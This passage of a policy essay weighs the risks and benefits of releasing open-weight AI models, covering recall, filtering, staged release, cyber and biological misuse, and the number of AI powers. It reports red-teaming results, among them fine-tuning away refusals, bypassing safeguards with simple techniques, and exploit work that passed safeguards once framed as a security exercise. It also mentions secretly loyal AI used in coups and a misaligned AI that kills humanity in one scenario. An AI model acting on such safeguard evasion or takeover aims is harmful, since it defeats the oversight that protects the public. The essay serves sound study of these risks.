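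The largest models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, also need hardware that is hard to hide. If one of them proved dangerous, data centres could refuse to run it, which would amount to a partial recall. However, models that fit on a consumer graphics card have matched frontier models from about a year earlier, so this protection may not last much longer than a year. An organisation with its own eight-GPU server could also keep running the original model without being conspicuous.

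Supporters of open release argue that it helps people find faults. Researchers can check a developer's claims against a model's behaviour, and some research into how models work requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. This is an advantage over a closed model whose developer hides its faults. But researchers who first see the weights on release day will find any faults too late to stop the release. A developer could let selected auditors examine the weights beforehand, although fewer people would look.

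Closed models cannot always be recalled either. In the Rogue Replication variant, the American government sends Agent-2 out to conduct cyberattacks, and copies of it rent computing power from commercial providers. Someone at one provider notices, extracts the weights and sells access to them. OpenBrain cannot recall those copies, just as it could not recall weights it had published. An owner may also refuse to withdraw a harmful model because the harm serves its purposes. Amodei thinks the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. The owner of a closed model can therefore recall it only if the weights have stayed secure, and must also want to use that power responsibly.

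### Building safeguards into the weights

A developer can't recall a model's weights once they are released, but it can estimate beforehand how dangerous users could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss. The researchers assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to remove the model's refusals and make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

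The altered model refused almost no unsafe requests and lost little or no general ability. It was still weaker overall than OpenAI's closed o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger threshold. It beat o3 on only one of four internal biology tests, by one point. On simulated network attacks, every model scored zero without hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers agreed the altered model had not reached the threshold.

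The fine-tuned gpt-oss was usually the best open model at biology, but other open models were close. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those rivals similarly, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the weights will remain available, and a later attacker might have better data or software than OpenAI used. The study helped OpenAI decide whether to publish the model, but it did not make the published model harder to misuse. Wallace and colleagues also warn that a series of releases could eventually reach a dangerous level even if each adds little.

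Another approach is to prevent a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. One filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list. A more selective version passed those documents to a small classifier and removed only the ones it flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models' other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

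The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times better than safeguards added after training. But this fine-tuning took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at the $2 per GPU hour that DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. A serious attacker could spend far more, although finding enough suitable data might be harder than paying for the computing.

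Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user gives it, for example from a scientific paper. O'Brien and colleagues could reduce such use with a second safeguard, but none of their defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as their models, and their tests measured factual knowledge related to biological threats rather than the ability to carry out an attack, so the result may not hold for frontier models. Partial filtering may achieve little, since OpenAI halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss with no clear effect on its biology scores.

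Moonshot AI tried filtering on a much larger model, K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. The model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by only about a sixth.

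Hacking is probably difficult to filter out because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, and a good programmer can learn much of the rest. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate such closely connected abilities. The lower score also doesn't show how easily someone could undo the filtering by fine-tuning K3.1 Pro on the missing material.

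Modular training aims to confine dangerous knowledge to a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out of the public version. The developer could then keep the full version for trusted customers without training a second model. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei called research on this by Anthropic and the company AE Studio possibly promising, but gave no results. The method works only if training puts the right knowledge in the removable part, and users could still supply the missing information themselves.

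*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models after release, because developers can't rely on prevention alone. Such tools could help investigators identify which model someone used, but they wouldn't disable it.

### When waiting is worth the cost

A developer can release private weights later, but it can't recall them once they are released. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value". It can justify a delay even if immediate release would probably do more good than harm.

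Suppose publishing a model's weights brings 10 units of benefit a month for 24 months. The model has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cause 5,000 units of harm if the weights were public. Three months of testing would find 80% of such flaws. During the tests, the developer could instead offer a hosted service with half the monthly benefit, and a flaw would then cause 100 units of harm before the developer withdrew the model.

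| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 240 − 1% × 5,000 | 190 |
| Test for three months, then publish if no flaw appears | 99.2% × 210 − 0.2% × 5,000 | 198 |
| Offer a hosted service during the tests, then publish if no flaw appears | 198 + 15 − 1% × 100 | 212 |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how delay can be worthwhile even when the expected harm, 50 units, is only about a fifth of the expected benefit. The value of delay depends on what the developer learns in the meantime. If the tests found fewer than about 63% of flaws, publishing now would be better than simply waiting. Offering the hosted service during the delay lowers that threshold to about a third, because users lose less.

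Delaying a release prevents little harm if an equally capable model is already public. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a new model with what people can already obtain, while checking that small increases in risk don't add up over many releases. Delay also hinders defenders who want to run the model on their own systems, and a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't.

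Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2 in 2019. Selected security partners tested it first, then more users gained access through a service, and Z.ai published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but the published model could still do harm. Ament and colleagues later used it to build working attacks on Firefox.

Casper and colleagues discuss an intermediate option in which users run part of a model on their own machines and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. The developer could still withdraw its part. But the two sides have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily users could reconstruct the missing part.

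Governments also have to decide whether to wait for better evidence before restricting open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the US telecommunications agency NTIA found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended monitoring instead. Waiting avoids needless restrictions, which could drive away developers who might not return. But if the evidence later favours restrictions, they will come too late for any model whose weights are already public.

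## Mass access, misuse and defence

Nobody can recall a model once it is published, so its effects depend on what people do with their copies and how well others can defend themselves. In one influential account of mass access, somebody eventually uses a sufficiently dangerous capability to kill a great many people. In another, people use such capabilities to protect themselves from criminals and from anyone powerful enough to rule them.

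### Easy nukes and easy defence

*The vulnerable world hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been some shade of grey or white, where white stands for a technology that did more good than harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but people keep inventing things and can't undo an invention once it is made.

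Bostrom calls one kind of black ball "easy nukes". He imagines that physicists had found a way to build a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and an electric current instead of plutonium or enriched uranium. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson quotes some of Bostrom's guesses about what would follow. Governments might ban nuclear physics or try to get rid of all glass, metal or sources of current. Societies might split into factions that fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build another bomb from the ruins.

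In Bostrom's account, three features of the present world make such a technology fatal. States have limited ability to stop people before they act, global governance is weak, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to use the weapon. Avoiding disaster would require changing these conditions, for example through far more intrusive policing. Bostrom's example of a possible black ball is home biology tools that let anyone with basic training kill millions, though he doesn't try to prove that a black ball exists. An AI model that could supply the training would bring this example closer to reality.

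Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce such dangers without giving central authorities more power. His *d/acc* (2025) proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack and keeping them in many hands. He argues that democratic and decentralised politics does best when defence is easy, and he expects a war of all against all, then rule by the strongest, when it is hard.

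In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) questions the scenario's ending in which a misaligned AI kills humanity with biological weapons. He notes that people in the scenario can expect cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, yet have no comparable advances in protection against disease. He concludes that if humans as well as the AI had advanced biotechnology, extinction by pathogen would be far from certain.

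This reply's weak point is where the defences come from. In *AI 2027*, the most capable AI systems end up cooperating, so they could withhold a decisive defence or supply a poor one. Buterin's defenders need capable AI that the attacker doesn't control, which is one reason to want many people to have it.

Bostrom's claim concerns what happens by default, and Buterin proposes to change that default by making defence easier, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Whether Buterin's approach can work for a given capability depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether a lack of know-how is what stops them, whether the capability helps defenders as much as attackers, and how long defences take to build. These factors differ greatly between software and biology.

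### Buying time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner accepts that AI may make devastating attacks much easier, that some people will attempt them, and that society is not ready, but rejects the conclusion that governments must stop dangerous models from spreading indefinitely.

Her reason is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. If the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, governments would first have to watch enrichment plants and eventually anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year. Controls on the most advanced models are more practical, because training them takes a great deal of hardware, but a terrorist doesn't need one of those models.

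Toner instead treats the lag between closed and open models as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. For software, preparation might include training power grid operators and building new AI abilities into defensive products before attackers get them. For biology, it might include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many strains. Toner describes these examples as a non-expert's sketch.

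Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open release, and forecasters can lengthen it by recognising a coming capability earlier. If defenders need *D* months, open models arrive *L* months after the first closed model, and forecasters give *F* months' notice of that first model, people remain exposed for *D* − *L* − *F* months. With invented values of *D* = 36, *L* = 5 and *F* = 6, the exposure lasts 25 months. Doubling the lag would reduce it only to 20 months, while halving the time defenders need would reduce it to seven. The formula holds only if defenders start work as soon as they get the warning, which they rarely do.

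The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that access controls rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Temporary restrictions can still complement resilience by giving people time to build those defences. Toner warns that this may not be enough if several threats arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The argument also covers only misuse by people, and Toner is much less confident that societies can adapt to AI systems that try to take control themselves.

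### What defenders did with the Mythos head start

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to fix software flaws before attackers had a similar model. It gave access to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing.

Some of them used the time well. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to more capable models and to Mozilla's better techniques for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

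It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations, which were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the programme, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The model's clearest advance was in building exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. It was about seven months ahead of the previous trend in this area, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months.

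Mythos Preview gave the maintainers of curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, only one minor flaw and four false alarms. The result is disappointing as a test of the model but encouraging for defenders, because it suggests that repeated searches can use up most of the flaws that AI of a given level can find. If so, an attacker who arrives later with an equally good model will find little left, at least until programmers add new code or better models appear.

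The restricted release gave defenders little time to prepare. Yellow's *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense*, published the following month, reports that Lee Klarich, technology chief of the security company Palo Alto Networks, expected them to have three to five months. GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks unaided, came out in August, near the early end of that estimate. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular later found the model could finish three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

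Z.ai's security partners had the model for two weeks before its release, which was too little time for most organisations to do much, and its safeguards were weak. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models, though Anthropic competes with Z.ai. Stronger safeguards would have made only a limited difference once people could retrain the model.

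Attackers were already interested in such models. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing in June how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. Defenders gained from open models too. Z.ai said the same month that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

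### The race to install fixes

A software fix protects users only once it is installed on their machines. Until then, it can help attackers, because the changed code shows where the flaw is. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who update late, but Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the fix.

In Ament and colleagues' Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. Each attack was a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The model had up to 48 hours per version. No provider's safeguards stopped it, though the researchers had described the work as a security exercise.

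The six versions came out within six weeks, so Mozilla was already releasing updates about once a week. But some fixes became public before a release that did not include them. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them from test versions to ordinary users faster. Mozilla's large effort in April either missed the unpublished flaw that the latest attacks also needed or came before that flaw existed.

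Keeping source code closed protects software less than one might expect. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview, working without the source code, turned eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows into complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The model also turned eight of 18 Firefox fixes into working attacks. Anthropic puts the median delay between a fix and its release in Firefox at 19 days, and finds that businesses can take weeks or months more to install updates, which leaves plenty of time for an attacker who needs two days to build an attack.

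The programmer jyn argues that deploying fixes is now harder than finding flaws. Hospitals and utilities may have equipment that they can't restart at will or that its maker no longer supports. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* cites Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure may take years. It also predicts that restricted release will give well-resourced organisations only a temporary advantage.

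The evidence doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders have the overall advantage in software, but it shows that the balance varies with the speed of updates. A browser maker can largely eliminate the delay before users get a fix by changing its release process, but a hospital with ten-year-old machines can't, even with free access to the same AI model.

### What a download leaves out

Nathan Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written for Interconnects the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, argues that weights are only one part of what makes a closed system dangerous. An attacker also needs software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks, and enough computing power to run it. Lambert guessed that a model the size of Mythos would need around 100 high-end GPUs, costing about $10,000 a day. In Lambert's view, the best attackers would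 gain better tools, but this would not be "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

The Firefox experiment supports part of this objection, because Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 developing and testing their setup. A teenager with the same weights and no budget would probably have failed.

But these obstacles are likely to shrink. Once somebody has built the supporting software, others can copy it. Saxe expects criminals to sell it, along with access to open models running on hidden servers, as they already sell stolen passwords and malware. The hardware estimate is also out of date. Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion weights according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At about 4.5 bits each, the weights would take up about 180 gigabytes, roughly a ninth of what Kimi K3 needs. In jyn's view, anyone with some savings can run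 Flash day and night. Flash is presumably weaker than the full model, but an attacker can let it try many times.

Lambert's objection also applies to defenders, because a small hospital lacks the tools, computing power and staff as much as a small-scale criminal does. These shortages therefore delay mass use by both attackers and defenders. They probably give organised groups more of an advantage over individuals than they give defenders over attackers.

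### Why biology is different

Hacking ability may spread faster than other dangerous skills. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) expects open models to stay closest to the frontier in coding, because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works. Computers can't check most laboratory work as easily, so open models might lag the frontier in biology by more than the four to seven months measured for hacking.

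Very few people have tried to kill on a large scale with biological weapons, and most have failed. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that among the non-state attacks in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents, the median number of deaths is zero. Most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, also don't spread from person to person, so an attacker can't start an epidemic with them. This record is reassuring only if the attackers failed for reasons that AI can't remedy. If they mainly lacked skill, expert advice from an AI might help future attackers succeed.

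*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models. The help made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks. The trial is better evidence than a written test because it also measures practical skills, which people usually learn by doing.

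However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and both open and closed models have improved greatly since. It also doesn't show how much AI helps people with some training, who might gain more from an adviser because they can already do the basic work. And a trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If the two groups were the same size and a tenth of the unaided novices succeeded, AI would have had to nearly triple that share for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

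In Anthropic's July statement, Dario Amodei disputed the claim, made in an open letter from technology companies, that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme.

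The claim about defence is stronger than the claim about attackers, which is only a forecast. The first authorised Covid-19 vaccines came about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and much of the world waited far longer for a dose. A vaccine maker with a better AI model would still have to run trials, build factories and reach billions of people. A defender who downloads a model can start fixing software flaws the same day, but the download helps much less in biology, because a lack of knowledge is not the main thing that slows defence there.

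Buterin's answer is strongest for defences that work against any pathogen, such as cleaner indoor air, early detection and stocks of good masks, because people can put these in place before an attack. Toner recommends several measures of this kind. But somebody has to pay for them years in advance, and the asymmetry that Amodei describes remains until they are in place.

The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that developers can't detect somebody working towards a weapon when that person runs a capable open-weight model on their own hardware. Governments can still watch for purchases of dangerous materials and orders of synthetic DNA, so those checks matter more as models spread.

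### Whether small attacks come first

Alexander's case for waiting depends on governments reacting strongly to a first small disaster. Events in 2026 suggest that a government can move quickly even before anyone has died. On 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable model. The White House responded with export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable and Mythos, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*.

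But the order worked because both models were closed. After a small attack, a government can ban further open-weight releases, but it can't recall the models already released. The argument therefore holds only if those models are too weak for the large attack, even after attackers have had years to improve their tools.

Hacking has partly followed his pattern, with modest attacks coming early. The attack on Taiwan's government did not stop Moonshot AI from publishing the stronger K3.1 Pro three months later, so it was evidently too small or too far away to set off the reaction he predicts. Waiting for a larger warning is a tolerable risk with hacking, because defenders can repair most damage to software.

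Alexander concedes that in biology, no small attack may come before AI makes a catastrophic one possible. His figure for past attacks strengthens this objection, because if half of all attempts harm nobody, many may pass without alarming anyone. Suppose again that attempts come once every two years on average, an invented rate, but that only half of them are noticeable. The chance of no warning then rises from about 7% to 27% if effectiveness doubles every seven months, and from 22% to 47% if it doubles every four months.

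Hacking incidents might provide a warning sooner, but that warning would have to lead governments to invest in defences against disease, which is a separate task for other agencies.

### Which harms faster diffusion makes worse

The effect of a shorter lag depends on the harm.

| Harm | Effect of faster diffusion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started by a small group | Worse | Defence takes years and gains little from wider access to models |
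| Break-ins at organisations that update slowly | Worse | Attackers get the tools before fixes are installed |
| Break-ins through browsers and similar software | Somewhat worse at first, then roughly neutral | Makers can find flaws with the same models and ship fixes quickly |
| Attacks by leading states | Roughly neutral | They have other ways to get capable models |
| Fake sexual images of real people | Roughly neutral | Anyone can already download models that make them |
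| Harm to defenders whom closed providers refuse, such as Hugging Face | Better | They can run a capable model without permission |
| Abuse of power by whoever controls the best closed models | Better, within limits | People have an alternative, though an older one |

The judgement about pandemics is the most important and rests on the least direct evidence. Nobody has shown that a current open-weight model lets a novice make a pandemic weapon, and the one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit from older models. A longer lag would still be valuable for this risk, because a single success could kill millions and the relevant defences take so long to build.

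For hacking, the case for delay is strongest just after a sudden advance such as Mythos Preview, when defenders have many newly findable flaws to fix. The case weakens as they fix them, and keeping the best tools from defenders eventually does more harm than good. A restricted release that included more hospitals, utilities and small software projects would have made better use of the same five months.

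## Diffusion speed and the number of AI powers

The British Open Frontier scenario combines strong open-weight models with many competitors at the frontier, but one can come without the other. According to Lawfare, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published its own AI model in June 2026, which it had built from Alibaba's Qwen. Nobody can take that model away from the city, but Rio still depends on Alibaba or another developer for a better one. Whether faster diffusion creates many AI powers depends on whether the ability to develop frontier models spreads, or only the models themselves.

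### How openness tightens the race

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) considers what would happen if AI developers published their source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as they had them. Everyone could use the same methods, so developers would differ mainly in compute and data. More of them would be near the frontier, and the leader would have less time before others caught up.

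Bostrom's main worry is that a shorter lead gives the leading developer less time for safety work. Suppose an advanced AI system works but needs six more months of work on its controls. A developer a year ahead can do the work and stay in front, but one only a month ahead would lose its place to any rival that skipped the work. A larger field is more likely to include such a rival. The same problem arises if safety makes a system less effective. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower, only a developer with a long lead can use it and stay in front.

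Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, or that a "singleton" will emerge, which is Bostrom's term for a world with a single coordinated decision-maker at the highest level. Someone could welcome the first effect and regret the second, because a singleton could represent many people's wishes and would be able to settle disputes that separate powers can't.

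Whether existing powers gain from openness depends on what is scarce. If hardware is scarce, influence goes to the governments and companies that can already pay for it, but openness helps small groups if the only thing missing is one last idea. Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers competes against 100 groups of ten. If they all build on shared ideas, each competitor's chance of winning might be proportional to its size, and the laboratory would win half the time. Size matters more if they all work in secret, because each has to make every discovery alone. If the chance of winning then grew with the square of a competitor's size (an assumption invented for this example), the laboratory would win 99% of the time.

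Bostrom expected openness to do good in the near term. For the long term, he thought closer competition would make AI harder to control, and that its political effects would probably increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also thought outsiders could correct a developer's wishful thinking about safety, and that developers who expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to race. But a developer hasn't really committed itself to sharing if it can return to secrecy at the decisive moment.

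### Users, owners and builders

Bostrom's definition of openness doesn't mention trained weights, which are now the main thing open developers publish. Published weights give people a finished model, whereas published methods only help them build one. "Many AI powers" can therefore describe three different worlds.

| World | Routes that lead to it | What people still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Many users of a few suppliers' models | Cheap closed services | The supplier and its government, which can end access |
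| Many owners of capable models | Open release, and theft if the thief posts the weights online | Hardware to run the model, and somebody else's next model |
| Many builders at the frontier | Replication, helped by published or stolen methods | Large amounts of compute and skilled staff |

Users who rely on a foreign company for access to a model can lose it suddenly. In June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company had extended Mythos access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, 2026). The government later reversed the order, but it had confirmed a fear that Lawfare (2026) described in February, that Washington might restrict access or use other countries' dependence as leverage. Users running downloaded weights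 would have kept access to their models.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as a model without borders. Lawfare treats this release and Rio's, a day later, as responses to the order. Only their timing and marketing could have been responses, because training such a model takes longer than a day or two. The two actors also differ in that Z.ai can build a successor to its model, while Rio only owns the model it released.

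Many national AI projects are in Rio's position. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts six built wholly or partly on models from France's Mistral, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones. It warns that many such projects will need a new base if Meta keeps its future frontier models closed.

Countries that obtain free model weights rarely go on to build their own models, because the weights don't come with compute. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that leading Chinese AI founders put their country about two years behind the United States because it has less compute. Yet the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, trail publicly available closed models by only two to ten months. If the founders are right, copying has narrowed the gap between models much more than the gap in the resources needed to build them.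 China's compute shortage also helps explain why its developers publish weights. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that doing so shifts the cost of running models to the countries that use them.

Freely available weights can let thousands of actors own AI models while only a handful build them. A scenario with many builders also needs cheap or widely available compute, or a new method that doesn't need much of it.

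### The case for spreading control

In 2015, OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk argued that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible, so that no small group would hold the power alone. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) considered the fear of such concentrated power justified.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. People who want to take power have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to one leader, either openly or because someone had secretly trained them to be. A few people might also have exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

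Open weights mainly reduce the danger from exclusive access. They reduce it most when the leading company sells its newest models, because others can then expect to own something similar within months. They reduce it much less if the company keeps its best systems private. Open weights may worsen the danger from loyal AI workforces, because a ruler would not need any company's permission to fine-tune a downloaded model to obey.

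The economic case for open models is more straightforward. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from NVIDIA and other technology companies, argues that open models lower costs and prevent customers from being locked in to one provider. The letter concedes that open weights carry distinct risks, and NVIDIA would profit if more organisations bought chips to run their own models. Still, lock-in is a reasonable concern. Three providers account for about 88% of American companies' use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection. Astral Codex Ten suggests that if AI becomes central to the economy, open weights could determine whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

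Customers get most of these economic benefits when many organizations have their own copies of capable models, even if only a few developers build them. A firm that can run a slightly older model itself can switch to it if its supplier raises prices.

### The case against

Agreements become harder as the number of AI builders grows. Three builders form three pairs that have to trust each other, and ten form 45. If each builder independently had a 10% chance of skipping a vital safety measure, the chance of at least one skipping it would be 27% with three builders and 65% with ten. The 10% is invented, and real builders would not act independently, because they would watch and imitate one another. Inspectors could visit ten large training projects, but they could not realistically find every copy of a published model.

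In a multipolar world, one with several independent powers, safety also depends on whether technology happens to favour defence. Bostrom gives the example of an engineered microbe that is cheap to make but prohibitively expensive to guard against. As with his "easy nukes", more independent actors make it more likely that the microbe will be released, whether through accident, blackmail, war or malice.

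Some people hope that many AI systems would keep each other in check. Bostrom doubts it, noting that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species they lived alongside. Systems that share a design may also share its flaws. This objection applies especially to open weights, because ten national models fine-tuned from Qwen would be far from independent checks on one another.

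Disaster might not require a hostile act. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagines automated companies that trade more and more with each other and gradually use up resources people need to live. No system seizes power, and competition keeps each company from stopping. Bostrom describes a similar trap in which owners keep copying digital workers until each one barely earns its running costs. A country that protected those workers would lose business to countries that didn't.

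These arguments support having a means of coordination, but they don't show that fewer powers are always safer. The Government Office for Science gives its lowest score for global cooperation to Transformation Economy, a scenario in which two American companies dominate, placing it below Open Frontier. Bostrom's mechanism also depends on how close the competitors are. Two evenly matched rivals may have no time for safety, while a leader two years ahead of ten followers has plenty. A scenario author should therefore specify how far ahead the leader is as well as how many builders there are.

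### Swapping one supplier for another

If AI has more owners, countries other than the United States and China could become more independent. In Open Frontier, middle powers such as Britain become more independent of American companies, but the Government Office for Science expects China's de facto standards to create new security dependencies. Western regulators have little influence over the leading Chinese systems, and China uses other countries' reliance on its infrastructure to gain power. The Centre for Future Generations likewise warns Europe that adopting Chinese open-weight models uncritically would replace one dependency with another.

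Lawfare compares the free weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China sold abroad two decades ago. Ethiopia came to rely on a Chinese supplier's network and needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. On this view, the free weights lead countries to adopt the technology around them, and the dependence comes from that technology. Lawfare goes too far in calling the weights useless without it, since Kimi K3 runs on American chips. A country could avoid much of the dependence by downloading Chinese weights and buying its hardware and hosting elsewhere.

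It would still need the next model, and China may stop publishing its best ones. In July 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access, up to a ban on public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Days later President Xi Jinping praised open source and called for tighter security in the same speech. Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Beijing has not decided how to balance the two. Cheung and Wang see it moving towards a tiered system, with basic models free, frontier models subject to security review and the most sensitive ones kept in China.

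Draft export controls followed in October. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, describes them as a potential shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says they show that Beijing can shut off the supply, though it isn't doing so now. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful Chinese models to stop being freely downloadable. Moonshot AI still published K3.1 Pro's weights in November, so the draft had not ended open releases by then. Bostrom's point about commitment applies to countries as well as companies, and a government that can end openness whenever it likes keeps leverage over those that rely on open models.

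Beijing's hold over users of Chinese open-weight models is weaker than Washington's over users of closed models. The American order ended access at once, while a Chinese ban would leave every existing copy running. Countries that rely on these models would fall behind gradually and could look for another source in the meantime, though the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost twice as far behind the frontier as K3.1 Pro at the start of December.

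How much protection a country gets from an older copy of an open model depends on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or other cheap alternatives. If the premium is small, no supplier has much leverage. If it is large and progress is fast, the United States has the means and motive to restrict its best systems, and last year's free model offers little protection. Winter-Levy advises middle powers to find something the leaders need, such as a key position in the AI supply chain. Building frontier AI themselves is much harder. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some freedom of choice.

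### One model, three release dates

Suppose several developers are equally advanced until one of them trains a model that triples the speed of AI research. The leader could publish the weights immediately, after six months or after three years. Assume at first that nobody else can build an equivalent model, that all the developers have the same compute, and that the leader's later models bring no further acceleration.

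While only the leader has the model, it makes three months of ordinary progress each month and its followers make one month of progress, so its lead grows by two months. Once the followers have the weights, they also progress at triple speed.

| Release | Leader's lead at release, in months of ordinary progress | How long the leader could then stop before followers caught up |
|---|---|---|
| Day one | 0 | No time |
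| After six months | 12 | 4 months |
| After three years | 72 | 24 months |

If a frontier model is released openly on day one, everyone with suitable hardware has it, and the leader can't pause without falling behind. If compute is unequal, though, the leader soon pulls ahead again, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model on its research.

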